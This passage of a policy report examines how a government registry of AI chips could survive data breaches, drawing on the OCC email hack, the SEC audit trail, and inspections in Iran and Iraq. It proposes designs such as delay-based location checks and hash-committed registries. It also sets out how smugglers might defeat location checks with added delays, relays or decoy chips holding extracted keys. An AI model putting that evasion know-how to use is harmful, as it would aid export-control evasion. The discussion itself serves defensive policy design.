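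Defenders use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Starks also reported a growing consensus that the widespread technology outages of November 2026 came partly from the rush to patch flaws that AI had discovered. Each patch closes a way in, so this work should lower the risk of theft in later years. An agency that patches in a hurry may take its own registry offline for a day, but an inspection regime can tolerate that far better than a theft.

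Ordinary defences were improving before these tools arrived. OMB scores agencies' security out of 100, and the number of agencies scoring above 90 rose from one in 2022 to 12 in 2023. By 2023 every agency had chosen software to detect intruders on its machines, though BIS did not install it on all of its machines.

The intelligence agencies have spent heavily as well. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (March 2026) described more automated searches for hidden intruders and a "zero trust" strategy, under which a network checks every request for data instead of trusting whoever is already inside. The announcement gave no total cost. Eight months later, hackers got into the unclassified system that ODNI shares with the CIA. One breach doesn't prove the money was wasted, particularly if most of it went to classified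 networks, which the hackers apparently did not reach.

That investment would do little for a registry at BIS, which is not an intelligence agency. BIS depends more on CISA, which job cuts have depleted, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Encryption would have kept CISA's chemical-security files unreadable, but the same article reports that it may be under threat. On December 2, the National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. A thief can keep an encrypted registry for years in the hope of reading it later, so a theft in 2027 that looks harmless could expose the registry's contents in 2032.

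The lifetime risk depends more on whether attackers keep their advantage than on the exact yearly risk today. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, argues that AI has upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that governments should encourage defensive AI to restore it. Suppose the yearly risk to a registry is 15 percent for two years, then drops to 3 percent as defenders catch up. The ten-year risk is 1 − (0.85² × 0.97⁸), or 43 percent. If the yearly risk stays at 15 percent, the ten-year risk is 80 percent. If defenders do catch up, a government that waited two years before collecting any data would face a risk of only 22 percent over the remaining eight, but it would have no registry to help detect smuggling during the wait.

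For a registry on BIS's ordinary networks, a fair estimate of the chance of a breach at the end of 2026 is 5 to 15 percent a year, given the faults that the auditors found and the new tools. That compounds to 40 to 80 percent over ten years. An isolated system with prompt repairs and few users might lower the yearly chance to 2 percent, which is still nearly one in five over the decade.

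## Judging whether a breach would end the regime

A 60 percent chance that intruders get into a registry within ten years is not a 60 percent chance that the regime fails. The result also depends on how companies, officials and foreign governments react to the theft:

chance that a breach ends the regime = chance of a breach × chance that the regime fails after one

The chance that a breach ends the regime is 6 percent if one breach in ten is fatal, and 54 percent if nine in ten are.

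After a breach, participants may withdraw, the government may narrow the law so that it collects less data, enforcers may be unable to detect violations for a time, or little may change. Each outcome has a close real-world precedent, but in most of these cases either the loss of data is disputed or something other than the breach explains part of what followed.

| Outcome | Case | Loss of data | Link between the loss and the outcome |
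| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants withdraw | US banks and their regulator, 2025 | Confirmed | Direct, but the banks gave up only electronic filing |
| Participants withdraw | Iraq and UN weapons inspectors, 1998 | US interception confirmed, extent disputed | Partial: Iraq feared spying, but barred inspectors before the main press reports |
| Law narrowed | US stock-trade database, 2025 | None cited | Officials feared a future breach |
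| Enforcement blinded | Nuclear inspections in Iran since June 2025 | Alleged | Weak: military attacks explain most of it |
| Little changes | Nuclear inspectors' documents that Iran reportedly obtained | Inspectors report it, Iran denies it | Inspections continued for years |
| Little changes | US background investigations after 2015 | Confirmed | Investigations continued |

### Banks that stopped filing electronically

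The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises more than 1,000 American banks. Intruders read its email from mid-2023 until February 2025, when Microsoft alerted the agency to suspicious activity, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* reports that the breach involved over 100 accounts and more than 150,000 emails. Some described banks' financial condition, and PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks* says they may also have contained assessments of the banks' security weaknesses. An AI regulator that inspected developers would receive similar material.

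Several of the largest banks changed how they sent information to the OCC within weeks of its disclosure. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY had stopped sending it information electronically because they feared for their own networks. Banking Dive relays a report that Bank of America paused too, but Bursztynsky, in *Major U.S. banks pause data sharing with this federal bureau*, says it moved to electronic channels that it considered more secure. Citi changed nothing, and a source told Banking Dive that it had not routinely emailed classified information to the OCC.

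This is the clearest case of participants pulling back because a government lost their data, and they didn't pull back very far. The banks remained under the OCC's supervision and could still file on paper or flash drives, which is slower. Even so, the banks were now deciding how their regulator received information. GRC Report's *OCC Email Breach Prompts JPMorgan & BNY Mellon to Curb Data Sharing* reports that a former OCC enforcement official called this a fundamental challenge to the agency's power to examine banks.

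The banks stayed partly because a national bank can't operate without a supervisor. A company that needs an export licence to sell its chips is in a similar position. But the early model reviews under the June 2026 executive order are voluntary, so a developer that lost confidence in the government's computers could stop taking part. The same breach is therefore much more dangerous to a voluntary regime than to a compulsory one.

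Companies that stay can also press for weaker rules. In June 2025, financial trade groups complained that regulators had not followed recommendations for protecting data. The *Joint Trades Regulator Data Security Letter* (2025), from the securities industry group SIFMA, cites an inspector general's finding that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lacked controls on access to confidential information about the companies it supervises. Four months earlier, SIFMA had won a reduction in another government database.

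### Cutting down a database before a theft

The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database of trading in American stocks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had it built after the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 9 percent in under an hour (CFO Brew, *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). Regulators need to see who placed which orders through which brokers to reconstruct a crash or catch a manipulator. The database was originally meant to hold customers' personal details as well.

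On February 10, 2025, the SEC exempted brokers from reporting customers' names, addresses and years of birth. According to Markets Media's *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT* (2025), the SEC did this because a thief could use those details to impersonate customers and get into their accounts. The SEC did not cite an actual breach. SIFMA (2025) says the industry had been raising such concerns for a decade.

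The exemption left the database's main function in place. CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Alert 2025-02* (2025), a notice to brokers, limits the exemption to people whom brokers report under a code derived from their Social Security or taxpayer number. A regulator should still be able to see that the same person traded through two brokers, and can ask a broker for the name if the trades look suspicious. A thief who copied the database would get the trades and the codes. But exempting brokers from future reporting doesn't by itself erase what they have already filed, so the SEC would have protected more people by leaving the exempted details out from the start.

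Whether narrowing a law counts as failure depends on what the government cuts. Stock regulators can start an investigation without knowing who traded, because the suspicious pattern is in the trades. A chip registry could likewise drop its contacts' phone numbers, but it would lose much more by dropping owners' identities, since a sale is often illegal only because of who the buyer is. Legislators rushing to respond to a breach might not make that distinction.

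### A theft and a blackout in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In Iran in recent years, a reported theft changed little. The agency also lost access there for a long time, but no theft seems to have caused this.

On May 31, 2025, the IAEA told its member states that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said this had happened several years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). In a reply that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2025), Iran called the charge slander, said the IAEA had offered no proof, and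 cited the 493 inspections in Iran during 2024.

If the IAEA is right, Iran obtained the inspectors' files, and inspectors kept visiting the country for years afterward, more than once a day on average. This doesn't prove that the theft was harmless. A state that reads inspectors' files may learn what they suspect and what they have missed, and the number of visits can't show whether Iran used that knowledge to hide anything. The IAEA warned that the episode could undermine its work.

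American background investigations also continued after the breach of the Office of Personnel Management, although the breach harmed the people whose files were stolen. The government couldn't grant security clearances without the investigations, and applicants who wanted the jobs still had to fill in the forms.

The blackout in Iran began after Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, in a war that the United States later joined. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the agency stopped its inspections for safety reasons and decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors. On July 2, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA* describes the law as banning inspectors' access, reporting and new cameras.

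The suspension was partial in practice. The IAEA reported in February 2026 that inspectors had visited every undamaged site at least once since the attacks, except a power plant still under construction (Newsday). A second war began the next day, February 28. In November 2026, Grossi said the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). By then the IAEA had been unable for a year and a half to account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, which it aims to check every month.

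In June 2025 the Iranian news agency Fars, citing an unnamed intelligence source, also accused the IAEA of passing Iran's confidential letters to Israel, along with the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. TASS, the Russian state agency, relayed the claim. An Iranian outlet then published some of the documents behind it. JNS said in *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* that they did not appear to contain concrete evidence, though JNS, a Jewish news service, is not neutral either.

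Iran's formal complaints provide little support for the theory that a leak ended the inspections. That June, the head of its atomic energy organisation wrote four letters accusing Grossi of inaction and complicity in the attacks. The letters, which the IAEA published in a second *Communication from the Permanent Mission* (July 2025), do not mention leaked documents. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran attributed the suspension to security concerns and the IAEA's failure to condemn the strikes. "Security concerns" could include a fear of leaks, but the recent bombing of the sites gave Iran a sufficient motive without one.

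A smaller incident gives a better idea of the consequences of a real lapse. In May 2025, two inspectors at the Fordow enrichment plant accidentally took some pages describing its interior back to Vienna. The IAEA returned the pages within two weeks and said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. Iran still withdrew its approval of the two inspectors. The IAEA lost two experienced people but kept its access to the plant until the war.

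The Iran case is mainly useful for judging how quickly a loss of monitoring becomes serious. A state with near-weapons-grade uranium could make a lot of progress toward a weapon in a year and a half. A chip registry that goes offline is probably closer to FinCEN, which could accept late reports, because most chips will still be in the same buildings when the registry returns. A treaty that limits what those chips compute would allow less time to restore monitoring, because a prohibited training run could begin and end during a gap of a few months.

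### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In January 1999, newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security services. People often treat this as the standard case of espionage ruining inspections. The journalists Vest and Madsen (1999) wrote that the revelations ultimately ended UNSCOM.

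American officials confirmed part of the story. Lippman and Gellman reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (1999) that the United States had intermittently monitored the coded radio communications of Saddam's inner security forces for nearly three years, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. The Clinton administration said that UNSCOM had asked for help. It gave UNSCOM the intercepts about weapons and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

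Other parts remain in dispute. UNSCOM's former chairman, Rolf Ekeus, said UN inspectors had controlled the listening, while the former inspector Scott Ritter said the United States took it over in March 1998 (Global Policy Forum reproduces both accounts). A later report said American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to pick up Iraqi military messages. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that the White House and the State Department would not comment directly on that report.

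The order of events doesn't fit the claim that the revelations ended UNSCOM. Iraq barred inspections on August 5, 1998 and ended the remaining monitoring on October 31. UNSCOM's staff left just before American and British air strikes in December, and the main reports came out three weeks later. The revelations can't have caused a ban that began five months earlier, though they may have destroyed any chance that UNSCOM would return.

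Iraq's own suspicions are a more plausible cause. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) draws on captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discussed whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The same office hid Iraq's weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so inspectors who investigated the concealment would also learn about his security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved that office or the presidential palaces. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, yet it kept obstructing the inspections that might have proved this. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

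Unlike the theft at the OCC, this loss came from a government that helped run the inspections and kept some of the information they collected, so encrypting UNSCOM's files would not have prevented it. A treaty on AI chips would face the same risk if one state supplied most of the inspectors' equipment or software.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to test a general theory of why states so rarely agree to limit arms. They argue that states refuse to let inspectors go anywhere at any time because the inspectors would see things that would help an enemy in a war. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but they argue that this can't be enough, because a state could remove that fear by accepting unlimited inspections.

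Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Let τ be the chance that the monitor detects secret arming in a given period. An agreement has to satisfy two conditions:

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

Below τ_min, the monitored state expects to get away with cheating. Above τ_max, the monitor learns so much that it would do better to attack or arm than to keep the agreement. If monitoring has to catch 60 percent of violations to deter them, and the monitored state can safely allow enough access to catch 70 percent, the two can agree on a level in between. If it can safely allow only enough to catch 40 percent, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one. When monitoring reveals only whether a state is complying, τ_max is 100 percent and a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat.

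The theory explains some historical differences well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count without inspections. They failed to limit land and air forces, which would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would see how little it had in its stores. In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then concluded that it couldn't accept the same inspections itself. The two sides reached a treaty after American negotiators devised narrower checks, including a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

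Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their cases make up almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how important the cases are, not how much arming the trade-off caused. They chose cases that varied widely, but each also had other causes. In a later book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic politics, arguing that a change of leader or social unrest can create enough uncertainty for rivals to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

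For AI chips, the severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors want to know. The largest data centres are about as easy to count as battleships, so checking that they exist gives away little. Checking what the chips are computing is much harder, because a prohibited training run uses the same machines as a permitted one, and inspecting those machines could expose model weights and customers' files. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general difficulty that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states want to limit the military uses without giving up the civilian ones.

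### Adding a thief

One way around the trade-off is to send a neutral inspector who sees everything but tells the other side only whether the inspected state is complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both sides trust the inspector, and that a state may fear its rival will penetrate the inspector's operation and get the information the inspector was supposed to keep from it.

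Extending their argument to such a thief takes one more term. A state should join if

B > L₁ + q × L₂

where B is its benefit from the agreement, L₁ is its loss from what the inspector legitimately learns and passes on, q is the chance that someone steals the inspector's files during the agreement, and L₂ is the loss if they do. Rearranged, the highest chance of theft that the state can tolerate is (B − L₁) ÷ L₂. If B is 10, L₁ is 4 and L₂ is 20, the limit is 6 ÷ 20, or 30 percent.

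A 30 percent risk over ten years is about 3.5 percent a year. The estimate for a registry on BIS's ordinary networks was 5 to 15 percent a year, so a state with these numbers should refuse to join if the custodian's security were as weak as BIS's. An isolated system with a 2 percent yearly risk would be acceptable.

Improving security and storing less are both ways to meet the condition. The table holds B at 10 and L₁ at 4, and the values of L₂ are invented.

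| What the inspector keeps | L₂ | Highest tolerable risk over ten years | Equivalent yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything it sees, for the whole period | 20 | 30% | 3.5% |
| Everything, deleted after two years | 12 | 50% | 6.7% |
| Chip counts and results only | 8 | 75% | 13% |
| A pass or fail for each site | 5 | 100% | Any |

In the last row, the state would join even if theft of the files were certain. It would lose 4 to the inspector and 5 to the thief, and still gain 1 overall. In the third row, it would join at almost any chance of a breach in the range estimated for BIS. Halving L₂ helps the state as much as halving the chance of a breach, and a regulator can usually delete records, which lowers L₂, sooner than it can rebuild its networks.

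The table does not show that deleting records inspectors still need would lower B. Suppose deleting all records after two years cut B from 10 to 7. The tolerable risk would then be 3 ÷ 12, or 25 percent, lower than the 30 percent the state could tolerate when the inspector kept everything.

The state acts on its estimate of q, which may differ from the true value. Saddam's estimate was high and turned out to be not unreasonable. Iranian officials who believed the Fars report would have raised theirs whether or not the report was true. Because an unfounded rumour can drive a state out as effectively as a real theft, the custodian has to be secure and also give suspicious governments some way to check that it is.

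The same inequality explains why the American banks stayed with the OCC. For a bank, B includes permission to stay in business, which is worth far more than any plausible loss from stolen emails. B may be little more than goodwill in Washington for an AI developer in a voluntary review, so a small rise in q could make the developer leave.

### Surviving without being worth it

A regime that survives a breach is not necessarily worth having. Background investigations continued after intruders took files from the Office of Personnel Management, but that was no comfort to the people whose files they took.

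A government can test for this with the same inequality by counting everyone's gains and losses instead of one participant's. Suppose a chip registry would prevent $1 billion of harm over ten years, cost $200 million to run and comply with, and have a 60 percent chance of a breach. The registry is worth having if a breach would cost less than $800 million ÷ 0.6, or about $1.3 billion. Theft of a list of sites and chip counts would probably cost much less than that, but theft of a leading model's weights could cost more.

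The companies on the list would bear most of the loss from a theft, while the whole country would benefit from less smuggling. A registry can therefore pass this test and still leave the companies that have to file worse off.

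## Designing chip tracking that survives a weak record-keeper

Companies listed in a chip registry would lose less from a breach if the registry held less information, or if one intruder could reach only part of it. The hypothetical registry of 2 million AI chips at 400 sites is convenient for testing possible designs. It is safest to assume that its custodian protects it no better than BIS protected its networks when the auditors attacked them.

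### Five ways to keep the records

The simplest design is one government database. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that BIS build one so that officials can compare different companies' reports and look for patterns of diversion. Four other designs reduce what a thief can take, but officials lose some of their ability to compare reports and find these patterns.

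| Arrangement | What one breach exposes | What enforcement loses | Who has to be reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central registry on an ordinary government network | Every owner, site and count | Nothing | The agency's security staff and everyone with a login |
| Central registry on a classified network | The same, but a breach is less likely | Quick access for inspectors and foreign partners | Cleared staff, and whoever moves filings onto the network |
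| Records at chip makers, which officials query case by case | One maker's customers | Searches across all owners, and secrecy about suspects | Companies that profit from the sales |
| Records split between bodies | One part, such as buyers without sites | Speed, because two bodies have to cooperate | Each body, to refuse improper requests from the other |
| Registry of cryptographic commitments | Owners' names and the number of entries each filed | Nearly all searching | Owners, to keep their own records, and inspectors, to check a sample |

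A classified network mainly reduces the chance of a breach, and an intruder who succeeded would still get everything. Some records also have to leave the network. An inspector needs the address and serial numbers for the site he is visiting, so 20 inspections a year would put the details of 5 percent of the sites on inspectors' laptops. Careless staff can also undermine the network's separation, as BIS employees did with their classified logins.

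### Leaving the records with companies

A chip maker already keeps sales records for its own business. If the government left those records with the maker, an official who found a suspicious chip would give the maker its serial number and ask who bought it, and would learn nothing about other customers. American stock regulators now ask brokers for customers' names in the same way. BIS also leaves some detail with companies. Avellar and Grunewald note that data centres in its Validated End User programme for pre-approved buyers must keep inventory logs and send BIS a report twice a year.

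Nvidia's records may show only the first buyer, because some customers buy from server builders or resellers instead of directly from Nvidia. Officials would then have to trace the chips from company to company, and a reseller who took part in the smuggling could lie or lose the file.

Sellers may not want to find smuggling among their customers, and some of their staff may be involved. Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, one of them an executive. The men allegedly set up non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. A 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website says that recent smuggling cases raise serious questions about Nvidia's compliance practices.

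A query also reveals whom officials suspect. If BIS asks a chipmaker about one buyer, an employee there could warn the buyer. Officials could hide the real query among 49 others about randomly chosen customers. An employee who guessed would then have a 2 percent chance of picking the suspect, but BIS would receive the details of 49 customers it had no reason to investigate.

Intruders breach companies too, as Salt Typhoon did when it got into telephone companies' wiretap systems. Nvidia dominates the AI chip market, so a thief who copied its sales records would have most of what a registry would contain.

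This objection is weaker for sales records, because the maker will keep them whether or not the government has a copy. Suppose the maker has a 40 percent chance of a breach over ten years and the government has a 60 percent chance. If only the maker has the records, the risk of theft is 40 percent. Adding a government copy raises it to 1 − (0.6 × 0.4), or 76 percent, if the two risks are independent. The objection is stronger for records that would not exist without the regime, such as a daily log of location checks.

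Splitting the records between two bodies makes it less likely that intruders get all of them but more likely that they get some. Suppose the maker keeps each chip's serial number and buyer, an independent auditor keeps its site, and each has a 5 percent chance of being breached in a given year. Over ten years, the chance that intruders get into both is 16 percent, but the chance that they get into at least one is 64 percent. The split fails if both bodies use the same serial numbers, because a thief with both files could join them in minutes. Each body should use its own code for each chip, and a third body should hold the table that matches the codes.

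BIS does not yet accredit outside auditors for this work, so a split between makers and auditors would take longer to set up than a rule that leaves sales records where they are.

### Measuring distance by delay

A location check can confirm that a chip is in a permitted region without revealing its address to the custodian. The chip holds a secret key that identifies it. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the server times the reply. The number is unpredictable, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

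IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains how to convert the delay into a distance. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal makes the trip twice, so

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A cautious regulator could instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no radio or satellite link could exceed. That gives the 1,500 kilometres mentioned earlier.

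Satellite positioning would be more precise but much easier to fake. IAPS cites researchers who spent about $200 building a device that faked GPS signals, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls.

Timing checks suit Malaysia because it is far from China. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would take at least about 12 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, even if signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A compliant data centre 300 kilometres from the server needs at least 3 milliseconds over fibre, so a 10-millisecond limit leaves 7 for detours and congestion. Timing checks are harder in South Korea because Seoul is only about 600 kilometres from the Chinese city of Qingdao. A server in Seoul would have to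 require a reply within 6 milliseconds if signals travel at fibre speed, or 4 on the more cautious assumption that they travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

The custodian can then store "in the permitted region" and a date for each chip, and ask the owner for the address only before an inspection. It should delete the raw timings, because a thief who copied them could narrow down where the chips were. IAPS reports that recent methods can combine timings from many well-placed servers to locate a device to within about 10 kilometres in a typical case.

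*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to avoid creating that log. The chip contacts the server without identifying itself, works out its own position, and signs a statement that it is in an allowed area. This requires a secure processor that today's chips lack, whereas a time limit needs only software and servers.

Storing a region instead of an address weakens enforcement. If an owner moves 2,000 chips from the declared building to another in the same country, they will still pass the check. The CNAS working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. A single location check while the chips were in Malaysia would have passed, but repeated checks would have failed after the move. The regime should therefore prioritize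 frequent checks over precise ones.

### How location checks fail

Internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS found that signals between Seoul and Shanghai took an average of 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. It estimates that more than half of chips that are where their owners say they are might fail a check based on the speed of light in a vacuum. Some of these chips can pass if the owner repeats the check, because one fast reply is enough to prove that a chip is close to the server. Repeating it doesn't help if the route is always slow, so the regime needs servers near the data centres.

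A regulator could also allow more time, but this would help smugglers. With a limit of 30 milliseconds, a chip in Hainan could pass the check in Kuala Lumpur over a private fibre line. At IAPS's prices of $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, a 1,900-kilometre line would cost about $120,000 to $1.8 million a month. That might be worth paying to hide thousands of chips.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports critics' argument that a smuggler could fool location checks by adding artificial delays or sending the signal through an intermediate computer. Both tricks add time, which makes the chip seem farther away, so they would not defeat a simple time limit. They do work against systems that combine several timings to estimate a position. IAPS cites an experiment in which added delays moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 percent chance of escaping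 detection.

A smuggler could also extract a chip's secret key and put it in a decoy that stays in Malaysia and answers location checks in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) warn that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand an advanced attacker with physical access. They propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences, which affect the order in which parts of the chip update a shared counter when they all try at once. In their test of 24 Nvidia H200 chips, the method matched 98.8 percent of single runs to the right chip, and 100 percent when it used pairs of runs.

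The fingerprint method is not ready to replace keys. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a smuggler who made it 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 kilometres of distance. The method would also give a weak custodian a new secret to protect. A checker using keys needs only each chip's public key, which is useless to a thief, but one using fingerprints has to store the expected answers, and anyone who stole them could program a decoy to reply correctly.

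Chips can't respond to location checks during shipping and storage, so smugglers can divert them before the first check. CSIS adds that some data centres have no outside connection and that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing response is weak evidence of smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* recommends periodic on-site audits of offline facilities. Response times also can't show who is using a chip. CSIS points out that a chip in Singapore could be used by an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

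### What exists at the end of 2026

Engineers have demonstrated a basic version of the delay check on Nvidia's H100 chips. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that Nvidia had built its own version as an optional software update. The update reached the newer Blackwell chips first, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

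NVIDIA said on November 30, 2026 that this software, Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, or about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips. The number should rise now that specialist AI cloud companies abroad have to install it. Bloomberg described the new policy as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

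The industry's public doubts about feasibility seem overstated. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. A check that works may still not be secure, and Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether its technology could prevent smuggling.

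The cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. CSIS estimates that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, as do Avellar and Grunewald. CSIS estimates 100 to 500 servers, which works out at $25,000 each per year. Even $12.5 million a year is only about $6 for each chip in the hypothetical registry. But CSIS said the trusted network did not yet exist and would need considerable international coordination.

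### A registry of sealed entries

A custodian can hold a complete registry without being able to read it. The method uses a hash, a calculation that turns any record into a short code. Changing one letter of the record changes the code completely, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the record. For the hypothetical registry, it would work like this:

1. For each chip, the owner writes an entry with its serial number, site and status, and adds a long random value.
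2. The owner hashes the entry together with the random value, keeps both, and files only the resulting code. This code is the cryptographic commitment.
3. The custodian arranges the 2 million codes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs and hashes the results, and continues until one code is left. This takes 21 rounds, because 2²¹ is 2,097,152.
4. The custodian publishes the final code, called the root.

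An inspector picks an entry at random to check and asks the owner to reveal the record and its random value. The custodian supplies 21 hashes, one from each level of the tree. If the inspector combines these with the revealed record and arrives at the published root, the record is exactly what the owner filed. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 672 bytes.

The random value prevents guessing. Without it, a thief who knew a chip's serial number could hash it with each combination of the 400 sites and three possible statuses. A computer could test all 1,200 combinations in a fraction of a second, and one would match. A 32-byte random value has 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, which is too many to test.

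A thief who copied the custodian's files would get 64 megabytes of meaningless codes and a list of owners with the number of entries each had filed. The custodian needs that list to know whom to ask when an inspector picks an entry. The list has some commercial value, but it contains no addresses.

### How many entries to open

If a share f of the entries is false and an inspector checks n of them at random, then

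chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of registry entries are false, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of them. The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the registry, but it rises sharply as the share of false entries falls.

| False entries among 2 million | Share | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
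| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 5% | Almost certain | About 60 |
| 20,000 | 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 200 | 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

The dealer who had 2,000 smuggled chips marked as destroyed would have a 74 percent chance of escaping 300 checks. Sampling is better at showing that a registry is broadly honest than at catching one moderately large smuggler. To catch a smuggler like that, inspectors should check more entries from owners who look risky.

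Opening an entry proves only what the owner filed, so someone still has to confirm that the chip is there. A random sample of 300 chips would be spread over about 110 of the 400 sites, and inspectors who make 20 visits a year would need more than five years to visit them all. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a check that takes less work. BIS picks a serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip with that number to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from China in time.

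The return checks would disrupt owners very little. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which owners replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, the owners in the hypothetical registry would already replace 9,000 chips a year, and 300 returns would add about 3 percent to that number. But embassy staff would need secure storage and training to spot a swapped serial number.

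### What sealed entries miss

Undeclared chips are the largest gap. An inspector who samples the registry can only pick chips that are listed, so an owner who hid 50,000 chips and described the rest honestly would pass every check. Sampling from the manufacturers' production records instead, and asking who has each chip, would reveal chips that were made and sold but never registered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes something close to this, with random checks on chips' owners and locations from manufacture to destruction.

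Production records can also mislead inspectors. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. TSMC's files would have listed those chips under the front companies' names, and the front companies could have filed a matching entry for each one.

Officials also can't run some searches that are easy in an ordinary registry. An ordinary database can flag two owners claiming the same chip, but their sealed entries look unrelated because the random values differ. To reveal duplicates, owners could attach a code that is always the same for a given serial number, as stockbrokers do for their customers. A body other than the record-keeper would have to hold the key that generates those codes, or a thief could use it to identify the chips.

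An owner might also claim to have lost the random value for an inconvenient entry. The rules should treat an entry as false if the owner can't open it. Honest owners would then need good backups, which might burden a small data centre.

The sealed registry's main advantage is that it exposes tampering. If an intruder changes an old entry, the root no longer matches the one the custodian published, and anyone who kept a copy can see the difference. Registries change every day, so the custodian should add each sale or retirement as a new entry and leave the old ones in place. A corrupt clerk could still add a false "destroyed" entry, but he couldn't erase the date he added it. Web browsers already rely on similar hash trees to expose fraudulent website certificates.

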